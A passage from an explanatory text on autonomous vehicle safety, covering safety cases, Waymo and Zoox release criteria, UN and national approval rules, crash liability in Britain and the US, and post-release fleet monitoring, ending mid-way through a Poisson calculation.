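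Suppose a reviewer notices that all 3,000 trips took place in daylight, so they didn't test whether headlight reflections on a wet road at night cause errors in the software's estimate. Engineers call a doubt that could overturn a claim a *defeater*. The operator then makes 600 trips on rainy nights, and on three of them the estimate is off by more than 30 cm. If the true rate were one in 1,000, three or more such errors would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so goal 2 is probably false at night. More daylight trips can't fix this, but the operator can give more weight to the lidar measurement of the kerb and repeat the night trips, or stop driving on rainy nights and narrow goal 1 to match.

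### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but a narrower one. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) quotes the standard's definition, under which the developer has to argue that no safety requirement for the item is missing and use evidence from development to show that the item meets them all. This would cover a short circuit in the steering motor, but not a reflection that the software mistakes for a lane line, which falls under ISO 21448. Neither standard requires a single argument about the whole service.

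UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, does call for that. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes a claim-based case that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes, including its safety culture and the reliability of its tools. In the rain branch of such a case, an assessor could ask who checks the drains and whether anyone has checked the program that compared the lane estimates with the survey. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so the developer has to justify its own.

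ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance for Levels 3 and 4. It covers the work from choosing a risk target through design and validation to monitoring the cars and managing changes in service. A developer can use it alongside UL 4600, which concentrates on the safety argument, because ISO/TS 5083 concentrates on the engineering that produces the evidence. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it appeared in April 2025. The guidance is not yet settled, since ISO listed it for revision that December.

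A safety case for a supervised vehicle needs different claims from one for an unsupervised vehicle. Aurora wrote separate cases for lorries with and without a person on board. Those for supervised lorries include claims about how the company hires and trains the supervisors, and whether they can control the vehicle.

### York's guidance and Assurance 2.0

The standards leave much of the argument's structure to the developer. Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, provide reusable GSN patterns and eight stages of work for filling them in, from describing the operating conditions to verifying the finished system. They divide the top claim into safety inside the operating conditions and safety outside them. In the rain branch, goals 2 and 3 fall under safety inside the operating conditions, and goal 4 concerns the boundary. The taxi would also need an argument that it stays safe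 if a cloudburst arrives before it can stop.

The patterns also use a small black square to mark points where the developer must separately justify confidence in something the main argument relies on. For example, a square beside the list of hazards means the developer must justify confidence that the list is complete. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. The guidance covers only work before release and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so a developer can follow every stage and still have chosen a poor definition.

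Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, puts more emphasis on doubts. It allows five kinds of step in an argument (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). Four appear in the rain branch: making "heavy rain" precise, dividing goal 1, adding 30 cm to 20 cm, and attaching test results to a claim. The fifth replaces one claim with another that is equivalent or more useful. The engineers took this step when they tested on a track under sprinklers instead of on a street in the rain. In Assurance 2.0, such a step needs a *side claim* to justify it. Here, the side claim is that sprinklers make cobbles as slippery as rain does, which is doubtful because street cobbles also collect oil and leaves.

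Developers must also search for defeaters, then refute each one or openly accept the risk that remains. Their confidence should be so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it, which is a very high standard for a city street. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the developer Wayve, say that Assurance 2.0 still lacks good ways to measure confidence and check that nothing is missing. They propose reviewing each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. This would help with the rain branch, because somebody considering "machine" might notice that no claim mentions worn tyres. However, the headings are only prompts and can't establish that the case is complete.

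### Waymo's twelve criteria

A finished argument doesn't make the decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases new Level 4 software or hardware:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have found the causes of hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
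| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether tests confirm each requirement, and the risk from those they don't |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver when another road user causes a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, against human drivers |
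| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
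| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks by their deadlines |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can catch new dangers and restrict or suspend the service |

Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board decides whether to release and is accountable for that decision. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result.

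Waymo uses its safety case, not the review, to argue that the twelve criteria and the way it applies them lead to sound decisions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that crash data collected after release show whether the predictions were right.

Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets. They also don't combine the results into one number, because they consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. The board therefore has to use judgement to weigh, say, a predicted crash rate against a backlog of unresolved bugs, and outsiders can't see how it does so.

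### Zoox's single figure

Zoox (2026) estimates how many miles its cars will drive per collision, per injury and per death, and adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operation of the fleet, including mistakes by remote staff. The result must meet a target before any safety-relevant change goes ahead.

To combine such figures, one has to add the rates. Suppose the software causes one injury per 2 million miles, and the vehicle and the operation each cause one per 20 million. Per million miles, that is:

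0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.6 injuries, or one per 1.67 million miles

If the target is one injury per 1.5 million miles, the release passes. Suppose the car also meets a smoke-filled fire scene once in 50 million miles and injures someone every time. The rate rises only to 0.62 injuries per million miles, or one per 1.61 million, so the release still passes.

Zoox recognises this weakness, so it also requires the car to do at least as well as ordinary human drivers in a separate set of rare simulated conflicts. But these tests only help with situations that somebody has included. The recall of 105 cars over heavy smoke (NHTSA, 2026) came only a month before Zoox published its method.

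Zoox couldn't build up supervised miles in its own cars as Waymo did, because they have no steering wheel or pedals. It relied more on analysis, though it also tested the software in converted ordinary cars with people supervising. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that 3 million miles of driving now gave the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance could plausibly justify such confidence about collisions, which are frequent enough to count, but it can't for deaths, because human drivers would have about 0.03 deaths over 3 million miles at the national rate.

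### When the results disagree

Suppose the operator of our taxis has a new release whose predicted rate of injury crashes is 70 percent below that of human drivers. But in one group of simulations, where a cyclist swings out from behind a parked van in the rain, the taxi hits the cyclist in 20 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for the model driver.

If this conflict occurs once per 200,000 km of driving in rain, the taxi's weakness causes one extra collision per 2 million km. Fifty taxis might together drive 60,000 km a month in rain, so they would have about one extra collision in three years. That would hardly change the overall crash rate, and a trial of a few weeks would almost certainly miss it.

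Under Waymo's approach, the failed group would count against the release without automatically blocking it. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding some kinds of weather, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's mileage, or allowing fewer miles in cities where the risk is less certain. Zoox's published method appears stricter, since a car that does worse than human drivers on the rare conflicts fails that test.

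Cutting the fleet from 50 taxis to ten would reduce the expected collisions by four fifths, but each cyclist who met a taxi would be in as much danger as before. Keeping the taxis off streets with parked vans when it rains would remove most of that danger, though it would inconvenience some passengers. This restriction is better here because the operator knows about the weakness and can avoid it. Holding back the release isn't necessarily safer, because the current version may have a worse fault that the new one corrects.

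### How an assessor judges a case

An assessor can't repeat every test behind a large safety case. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, describes a three-stage method and has applied it to cases from several developers. The assessor traces the argument to safety cases that experts have already reviewed, then examines the quality of the evidence. For the rain branch, the comparison might reveal the missing claim about fouled sensors before the assessor reads any test logs, but it won't reveal gaps that are also in the reference case.

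Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, score each claim on whether the company has a defined procedure to support it and whether staff followed that procedure. They grade the status of the evidence separately. For goal 2, an assessor would look for written instructions on measuring lane errors in rain, then check some of the 3,000 trips against them. The evidence could still get a low grade if the trips used last year's software. Schnelle and colleagues say these scores aren't conclusive on their own. For example, a team can carefully follow a procedure that measures the wrong thing.

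The assessor also has to consider how much each result can support. The taxi stopped in time in all 40 showers, but that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 7 percent, so goal 4 has much weaker support than goal 2. Asking what the developer left out also helps. If the team discarded 60 trips because the positioning equipment failed, those may have been the trips in the heaviest rain.

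Independent review matters because the people who designed a test are poorly placed to notice what it misses. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those responsible for the methods it describes. The second group checks that the descriptions are correct, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so the company also brought in TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD examined its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that its safety case programme followed an industry best practice and an international standard. This is good evidence that Waymo manages its safety case properly, but it does not establish that the cars are safe.

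### Criticisms and replies

Critics argue that a safety case can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes. The main danger is confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a car is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. Searching for defeaters (reasons the safety case may be wrong) is the most direct remedy, provided the searchers can delay a release when they find one.

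Writing the case late makes this bias worse. Loba and colleagues find that carmakers often treat the argument as a task to finish after development, which tempts them to build it around whatever evidence they already have. They recommend developing the argument and the car together from the concept stage. If the taxi's engineers had written goal 2 before planning their tests, they could have scheduled night trips from the start.

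Confidentiality is harder to resolve. When a member of a safety engineering mailing list asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case, Ladkin (2025) replied in *Waymo cars coming to London* that he didn't know. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox has published its method but not its current figure or its definition of "significantly safer" than a human driver. Companies have some reason to withhold software details and security weaknesses, which they can show to an assessor in confidence, but they have much less apparent reason to keep a target crash rate secret.

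Aurora publishes a measure of progress on its safety case. At the end of October 2024, its driverless safety case was 97 percent closed, and Aurora said it would not launch until the case was complete. That commitment matters more than the percentage, because the last 3 percent may contain the hardest claims. Aurora has since closed safety cases for several driverless releases.

A software update can make even a complete safety case out of date. Retraining the network that finds lane lines, for example, would put the evidence for goal 2 in doubt but might leave the evidence for goal 3 intact. Torc, which develops driverless lorries, therefore stresses tracing each claim to its evidence and analysing what a change affects. Software can do part of this work. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a program, tried on an automated parking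 system, that runs the checks behind a case and returns either a complete set of supported claims or the step that failed. The program can rerun a test after every update, but somebody still has to notice when a new test is necessary.

Developers can also attach a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, to a claim and keep checking it after release. For goal 2, the operator could count the rainy trips on which the estimated lane centre differs from the one on the map by more than 30 cm. The claim allows about ten such trips in 10,000. If 25 of 10,000 rainy trips in a month show this difference, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the operator should treat goal 2 as false until it finds the cause.

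The indicator can appear to improve as the cameras get worse. If the software uses the map's lane centre whenever it can't find the painted lines, the two positions will agree on the trips when the cameras perform worst, and the count of disagreements will fall. The operator therefore also has to record how often the software relies on the map alone.

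## Getting legal approval and settling who is responsible

A company that considers its car safe enough may still need a government's permission to put it on the road. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve the design before anyone can sell the car, a process called type approval. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer itself declares that the car meets the federal safety standards and the regulator checks afterwards.

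### One taxi under both systems

Suppose the operator of our imaginary Level 4 taxi service wants to replace its cars with a model that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

In the EU, the manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. It submits the operating conditions, the hazard analysis, the test results and a description of how it manages safety. The authority, usually with help from a testing company, audits the manufacturer, chooses scenarios and witnesses tests. If the results are good enough, it issues a certificate for the design, and the manufacturer must show that the cars it builds match that design. Other EU countries have to accept the certificate, but each decides where driverless cars may operate. In Germany, a state authority must approve the streets where the taxi will operate, and the owner must appoint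 a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes.

In the US, the manufacturer starts with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags. None tests how an automated system drives. If a company adds sensors and driving software to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel, the car can meet every standard without a federal official examining the software. Waymo's present fleet is in this position, so Waymo did not need the federal approval that Zoox did, according to TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

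Our new taxi may drive very well, but it lacks the foot control that the federal brake standard calls for. The manufacturer can add a pedal, apply for an exemption, or argue that the standard doesn't apply to a car without a driver. It also needs any permission the state requires.

Self-certification is quicker, but a manufacturer's mistake may not come to light until the cars are carrying passengers. Type approval can catch the mistake earlier, but if the authority misses it, the mistake spreads to every country that recognises the certificate.

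### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, with matching technical requirements. It needed two because countries belong to two overlapping agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US. No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

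UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and the lawyer Gardner (2026) describe five main requirements. The last column shows how they apply to our taxi.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited procedures for controlling risk throughout the system's life | Decide who can suspend the service in a storm, and practise it |
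| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Show that the taxi stays in its lane in heavy rain |
| Credible tests | Combine simulation, track and road tests, and show that the simulator is reliable | Compare simulated braking on wet cobbles with track runs |
| Monitoring | Measure safety in service and report incidents and failures | Count the trips on which the lane estimate was wrong |
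| Data recorder | Store safety-relevant data in the car | Record when the taxi began to pull over and why |

Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An authority therefore has to judge the argument that a vehicle is safe, whereas under older vehicle rules it mostly checked measurements.

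The vote didn't make No. 185 law. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, but it was still a draft in a United Nations (2026) legal notice dated 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, so the earliest date is around the end of January 2027. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January and said a few manufacturers were ready to apply.

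Twelve members, including the US, China and the EU, voted to establish Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation was established that day, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

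National law also has to settle who may run a taxi service, who insures the cars, which traffic rules apply and who pays after a crash. Many older vehicle rules assume a driver, so the forum amended about 90 of them at the same session to work for cars without driver controls too.

Experts are already looking for gaps in the rules. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching method of assessment, and some assessments have no matching requirement. In another paper, the UK suggested that new rules may be needed for what a car must do when expected remote help doesn't arrive, as happened in San Francisco's blackout. Japan has asked whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Experts also disagreed about whether "other road users" should include animals, because some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to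 insects. The working group has three more years to deal with such questions. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### The older steering regulations

Three earlier UN regulations remain important for steering:

| Regulation | Level | What it covers | Who is driving | Status in December 2026 |
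|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 79 | 0 to 2 | Steering hardware and simpler steering assistance | Human | In force |
| No. 171 | 2 | Assistance that steers and controls speed | Human | In force |
| No. 157 | 3 | Lane keeping on motorways and similar roads | System, until the human takes over | In force |
| No. 185 | 3 to 5 | The whole driving task | System | Expected in early 2027 |

UN Regulation No. 79 is the closest to a traditional engineering rule. If a car's power steering fails, the driver must still be able to turn the wheel with a force of no more than 300 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift 30 kg. For lane-keeping assistance, the regulation limits the sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and the force needed to override the steering motor to 50 newtons. An unwanted swerve at 3 m/s² can still take a car out of its lane within a second, so the regulation depends on the driver being ready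 to overpower the motor.

UN Regulation No. 171 allows more capable Level 2 systems, including some that start manoeuvres themselves. Those systems must be designed to follow national traffic rules when they start a manoeuvre. If the driver starts it, the system only assists and doesn't have to ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. Some of the regulation's requirements are hard to verify by testing how the car performs, so authorities examine aspects of the design instead, such as its control strategies. Approval had therefore begun to shift from measurement to judgement before No. 185.

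UN Regulation No. 157 was the first binding international regulation for Level 3 automated driving. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. It still covers only roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so manufacturers can't use it to get approval for city driving.

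### No federal driving standard in the US

NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated driving on 10 March 2026. By law, such a standard must be practicable and have objective terms and test procedures, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standard, so a finished version is probably years away. Until then NHTSA offers voluntary guidance, which it is updating for the first time since 2017.

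The agency has moved faster on rules that hinder cars without manual controls. It has proposed changes to the standards for gear displays, windscreen wipers, defrosters and brakes, among others. According to a report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026), the change for wipers and defrosters would apply to cars that have no manual controls and no outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the windscreen. The second condition is sensible because a camera behind the windscreen also needs clear glass.

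States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California, the motor vehicle department issues permits for testing and deployment, and the utilities regulator issues separate permits for carrying passengers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires operators of driverless cars to obtain authorisation, but the law relies largely on the company's own statements that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition.

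### The exemption for Zoox

Zoox first certified that its taxi met the federal standards despite having no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In August 2025, NHTSA closed the investigation and let Zoox use the cars for demonstrations, on condition that the company remove or cover every statement that the cars met the standards.

To charge fares, Zoox needed a broader exemption. NHTSA invited public comments on the application in March 2026 and granted it on 31 July. The notice (NHTSA, 2026) exempts the car from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and occupant protection, until 31 July 2028. The legal ground was that the standards would otherwise keep off the market a car at least as safe overall as one that meets them. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to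 Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox still had to satisfy Nevada and California before it could offer paid rides there.

The exemption comes with an "operational authorization", which sets out how Zoox may use its cars. NHTSA can widen or change it as the software develops, without repeating the whole procedure. This is close to type approval, because an agency examines the service in advance and sets conditions. A company whose taxis have an unused steering wheel needs no such permission, even though its software may be just as new. This difference follows from the standards, but it is not a sensible way to manage the risk from automated steering.

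A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would raise the limit on exempt vehicles to 90,000 a year and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Congress had not passed it when NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption.

### The inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla chose the third option open to our taxi's manufacturer. On 3 September 2026 it began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the car complied with all applicable federal standards, but the agency opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that 1,000 vehicles are affected and says the agency will consider how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply.

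A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that one concerns the rule that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Others cover mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it did and then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

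Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and was given until 30 October. The public version of its reply is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

NHTSA doesn't seem to think manufacturers can ignore the present wording of the brake standard, even for cars without a driver. It required Zoox to get an exemption from the standard, which took months, and in June it proposed rewriting the standard for cars without manual controls. Tesla might argue that a rule about a driver's foot has no meaning in a car without a driver. This argument has some merit, because giving the Cybercab a pedal that no passenger was supposed to touch wouldn't make anyone safer.

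The inquiry won't show whether the Cybercab steers safely. Breaking the foot-control rule wouldn't mean the car steers badly, and it could meet every standard and still drive into a barrier.

### The EU, Britain and China

The EU has had type-approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate within a defined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. The first version was meant for small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of one type a year. The Commission last amended the rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Once No. 185 takes effect, manufacturers will also have an international route to approval, but vehicles will still need national permission to operate.

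Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but most of it is not yet in force. The government postponed the planned start of the system from 2026 to late 2027, but promised to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Under the Act, a car needs authorisation as self-driving as well as type approval. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must answer for how the car drives. If nobody in the car is responsible for it, the service also needs a licensed operator. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical side, while Britain still has to write the detailed regulations on authorisation, licensing and supervision in use.

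China supported the global regulation but, like the US, is not a member of the 1958 agreement. Its industry ministry said in June 2026 that it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standards will build on the UN text and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, including user training to prevent misuse. For now, Level 3 cars such as the Arcfox AlphaS reach the road through a pilot programme.

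### Fixed tests or safety cases

With a fixed test, the manufacturer knows in advance what the car must do, two laboratories should get the same result, and a court can check whether the car passed. Fixed tests suit self-certification particularly well, because the manufacturer doesn't have to judge its own safety argument.

Software can be tuned to a known test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and then reduced emissions. A driving system that is overfitted to a known test can produce equally misleading results, even if nobody cheated.

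A safety case can address the specifics of one service, such as the cobbles on our taxi's streets, but two authorities may reach different conclusions from the same document. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can choose which authority to apply to, so it has some reason to pick the more lenient one.

The US voted for global UN rules built around a safety case, but its own law requires objective standards. NHTSA could require manufacturers to have a safety case and check that the document exists, but it's hard to test objectively whether the argument is convincing. The most likely result is a limited set of driving tests, perhaps with parts of the UN rules added. That would still be an improvement, because a car that fails to stop for a pedestrian in a simple test shouldn't be on the road, however good its safety case is. The EU already combines safety cases with driving tests, which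 seems the better model as long as the authority keeps changing the details of the tests.

### Should the law require lidar?

The UN rules do not require a particular technology, so a camera-only car can be approved if its manufacturer shows that it is safe enough. A law requiring lidar would be easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a car has it. Lidar would also help in some conditions where cameras are known to perform poorly, such as low sun.

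A law that requires lidar doesn't ensure that the software uses it well. In thick fog, a car could comply with the law and still detect a dark object too late to stop. The requirement might also discourage manufacturers from developing better radar. Requiring a result makes more sense. For example, the law could require a car travelling at 100 km/h to detect a stopped vehicle at least 78 m away in fog, glare and darkness, or to slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see.

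Letting manufacturers choose their sensors works only if somebody checks how well those sensors perform. The US has had neither a lidar requirement nor a test of this kind, and NHTSA began examining how well Tesla's cameras work in glare only after crashes.

### Federal or state power

NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork of rules. Manufacturers reasonably object to the patchwork, since a lorry travelling from Texas to California shouldn't need different driving software at each border. Once a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state generally can't enforce a different standard for the same aspect.

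The states have been quicker to act, though. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the dragging crash and barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, when there was still no federal standard. A weak national standard could take away these powers without replacing them with anything as effective. States also know about local problems, such as which junctions flood. A workable division would have the federal government regulate the design and testing of the driving system, while states kept the power to restrict a service when it causes trouble on their roads. This division would be hard to apply to a ban on freeway driving, which can count as either regulating the system's design or restricting a service.

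### Whether regulators can keep up

An authority with a small staff can check only a sample of the claims in a safety case. Suppose a safety case contains 2,000 claims and an assessor needs half a day to check each one. Checking them all would take 1,000 working days, or about five people for a year. If the manufacturer issues four updates a year and each affects a fifth of the claims, rechecking would take another 800 working days a year, or about four people, for that one company.

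Two proposals discussed at the UN in October 2026 would reduce the work of getting approval. The Netherlands suggested auditing how a company develops and monitors its AI, so that the company wouldn't need a new approval for each updated model. An update could then cause a crash without anyone outside the company having examined it. The UK and its approval agency considered approving a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment. They warn in their paper that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it could be unclear which of them is legally responsible.

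Regulators depend on manufacturers for data. NHTSA is researching independent trip recorders that would let it measure what happened around a car without relying on the car's own sensors. This could help when a car misjudges the speed of an oncoming vehicle, for instance, because the car's own log would contain the same mistake.

Outsiders get even less data than regulators, and there seems to be no good reason to keep Tesla's entire answer on the Cybercab secret. A list of the standards Tesla considers inapplicable would reveal little about the design, since the lack of a brake pedal, for example, is already visible. NHTSA could publish the legal reasoning and main results so that outsiders could check the decision without being able to copy the software.

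### Who pays after a crash in Britain

Suppose our taxi hits a cyclist. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the cyclist claims from the car's insurer and doesn't have to prove which part of the software went wrong. If the car was driving itself and caused the crash, the insurer pays, though it can pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer or a garage that fitted a sensor badly. If the owner altered the software or failed to install an update they should have known was safety-critical, the insurer may be able to recover money from the owner instead.

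The 2024 Act adds rules on offences. In a car that can ask a human to take over, the Act calls the person in the driver's seat the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, the authorities can't prosecute that person for how the car drives, such as when it runs a red light. The user-in-charge still has to make sure the car is insured, and becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for a takeover runs out. The authorised company can face fines or lose its authorisation if the car drives badly, and it commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information.

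These protections don't cover Level 2 systems, where the driver remains responsible as usual. The 2018 Act also applies only to cars the government has recognised as self-driving, so the scheme will remain largely untested until the 2024 Act is fully in force.

### Who pays after a crash in the US

The US has no equivalent national scheme, so liability depends mostly on state law. An injured person can sue the driver for carelessness, the manufacturer for a defective product or inadequate warnings, and the operator for running the service badly. A jury may divide the blame among them.

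A Florida case shows how this works at Level 2. In April 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged drove through the end of a road in Key Largo at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

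Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The plaintiffs, who had already settled with him, replied that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the blame to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

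The verdict shows that telling drivers to pay attention may not protect a company that could have limited where its system works, but it doesn't mean that every Level 2 manufacturer is liable when a driver looks away. In Britain, the driver's insurer would normally have paid the victims first, and any dispute over Autopilot would probably have been between the insurer and Tesla.

Waymo develops the software for its driverless taxis and runs the service, so an injured person has an obvious company to sue but may still have to show that it was at fault. Responsibility will be harder to sort out if individuals buy Level 4 cars, because the owner, the carmaker, the software supplier and whoever maintains the sensors may all blame each other.

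Criminal law is even harder to apply to automated driving. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. With no supervisor in the car, there may be nobody to charge, or even to fine. Florida law treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged, but software can't pay a fine. Since July 2026, California has partly addressed this by letting police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

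Somebody has to establish what the car did, whoever the law holds responsible. In the Florida case, Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the moments before the crash, and an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and allow courts to order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence. If a manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

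## Watching the fleet after release and correcting faults

Approval is based on evidence gathered before release, but some faults appear only when thousands of cars are in traffic. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance which events to count, how many should raise an alarm, and how to respond to an alarm.

### What to count

Crashes matter most, but a small fleet has too few of them to reveal a new fault quickly. So operators also count more frequent events that point to the same weaknesses.

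| Event | What it can reveal | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Harm that has already happened | Other drivers cause many of them |
| Near miss | Conflicts that the car barely resolved | The car can't log a near miss with a cyclist it never detected |
| Hard braking | Late detections and phantom objects | The count also falls if new software fails to brake when it should |
| Lane departure | Errors in the lane estimate or the steering | The car may measure its position against the same wrong estimate |
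| Fallback | Faults, and situations the software can't handle | The count also falls if the software becomes overconfident |
| Traffic violation | Rules that the software misapplies | The software may not recognise its own violation |
| Exit from the operating conditions | Rain or fog that the car noticed too late | Exits that the car never notices are missing |

Most of these counts depend on the car detecting its own mistake, so an operator also needs outside evidence, such as complaints, police reports and a random sample of recordings for people to watch.

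The expected number of events should come from a claim in the safety case, such as the taxi's limit on lane errors in rain. Some claims are hard to check by counting events. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Level 4 car that must detect pedestrians at a crosswalk. The car can't count the pedestrians it misses, so engineers look for something else to measure. They can run several differently trained networks on the same image and record how often the networks disagree, or record the weather, time of day and speed, which affect detection. The operator can use a rise in disagreement to decide which recordings to check first, though it doesn't prove that the car is missing people.

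Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing such indicators early, because the car needs the sensors and data connections to supply them. Otherwise a company can lack the data it needs, as Tesla did when it couldn't consistently identify its own crashes in poor visibility.

### Six events where two were expected

Suppose our taxi operator claimed before release that its cars would cross a lane line without good reason at most once per 100,000 km. The fleet drives 200,000 km a month, so the operator expects up to two such events a month, but in November there are six.

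If the true average is two and the events are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of six or more:

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²÷2! + 2³÷3! + 2⁴÷4! + 2⁵÷5!)

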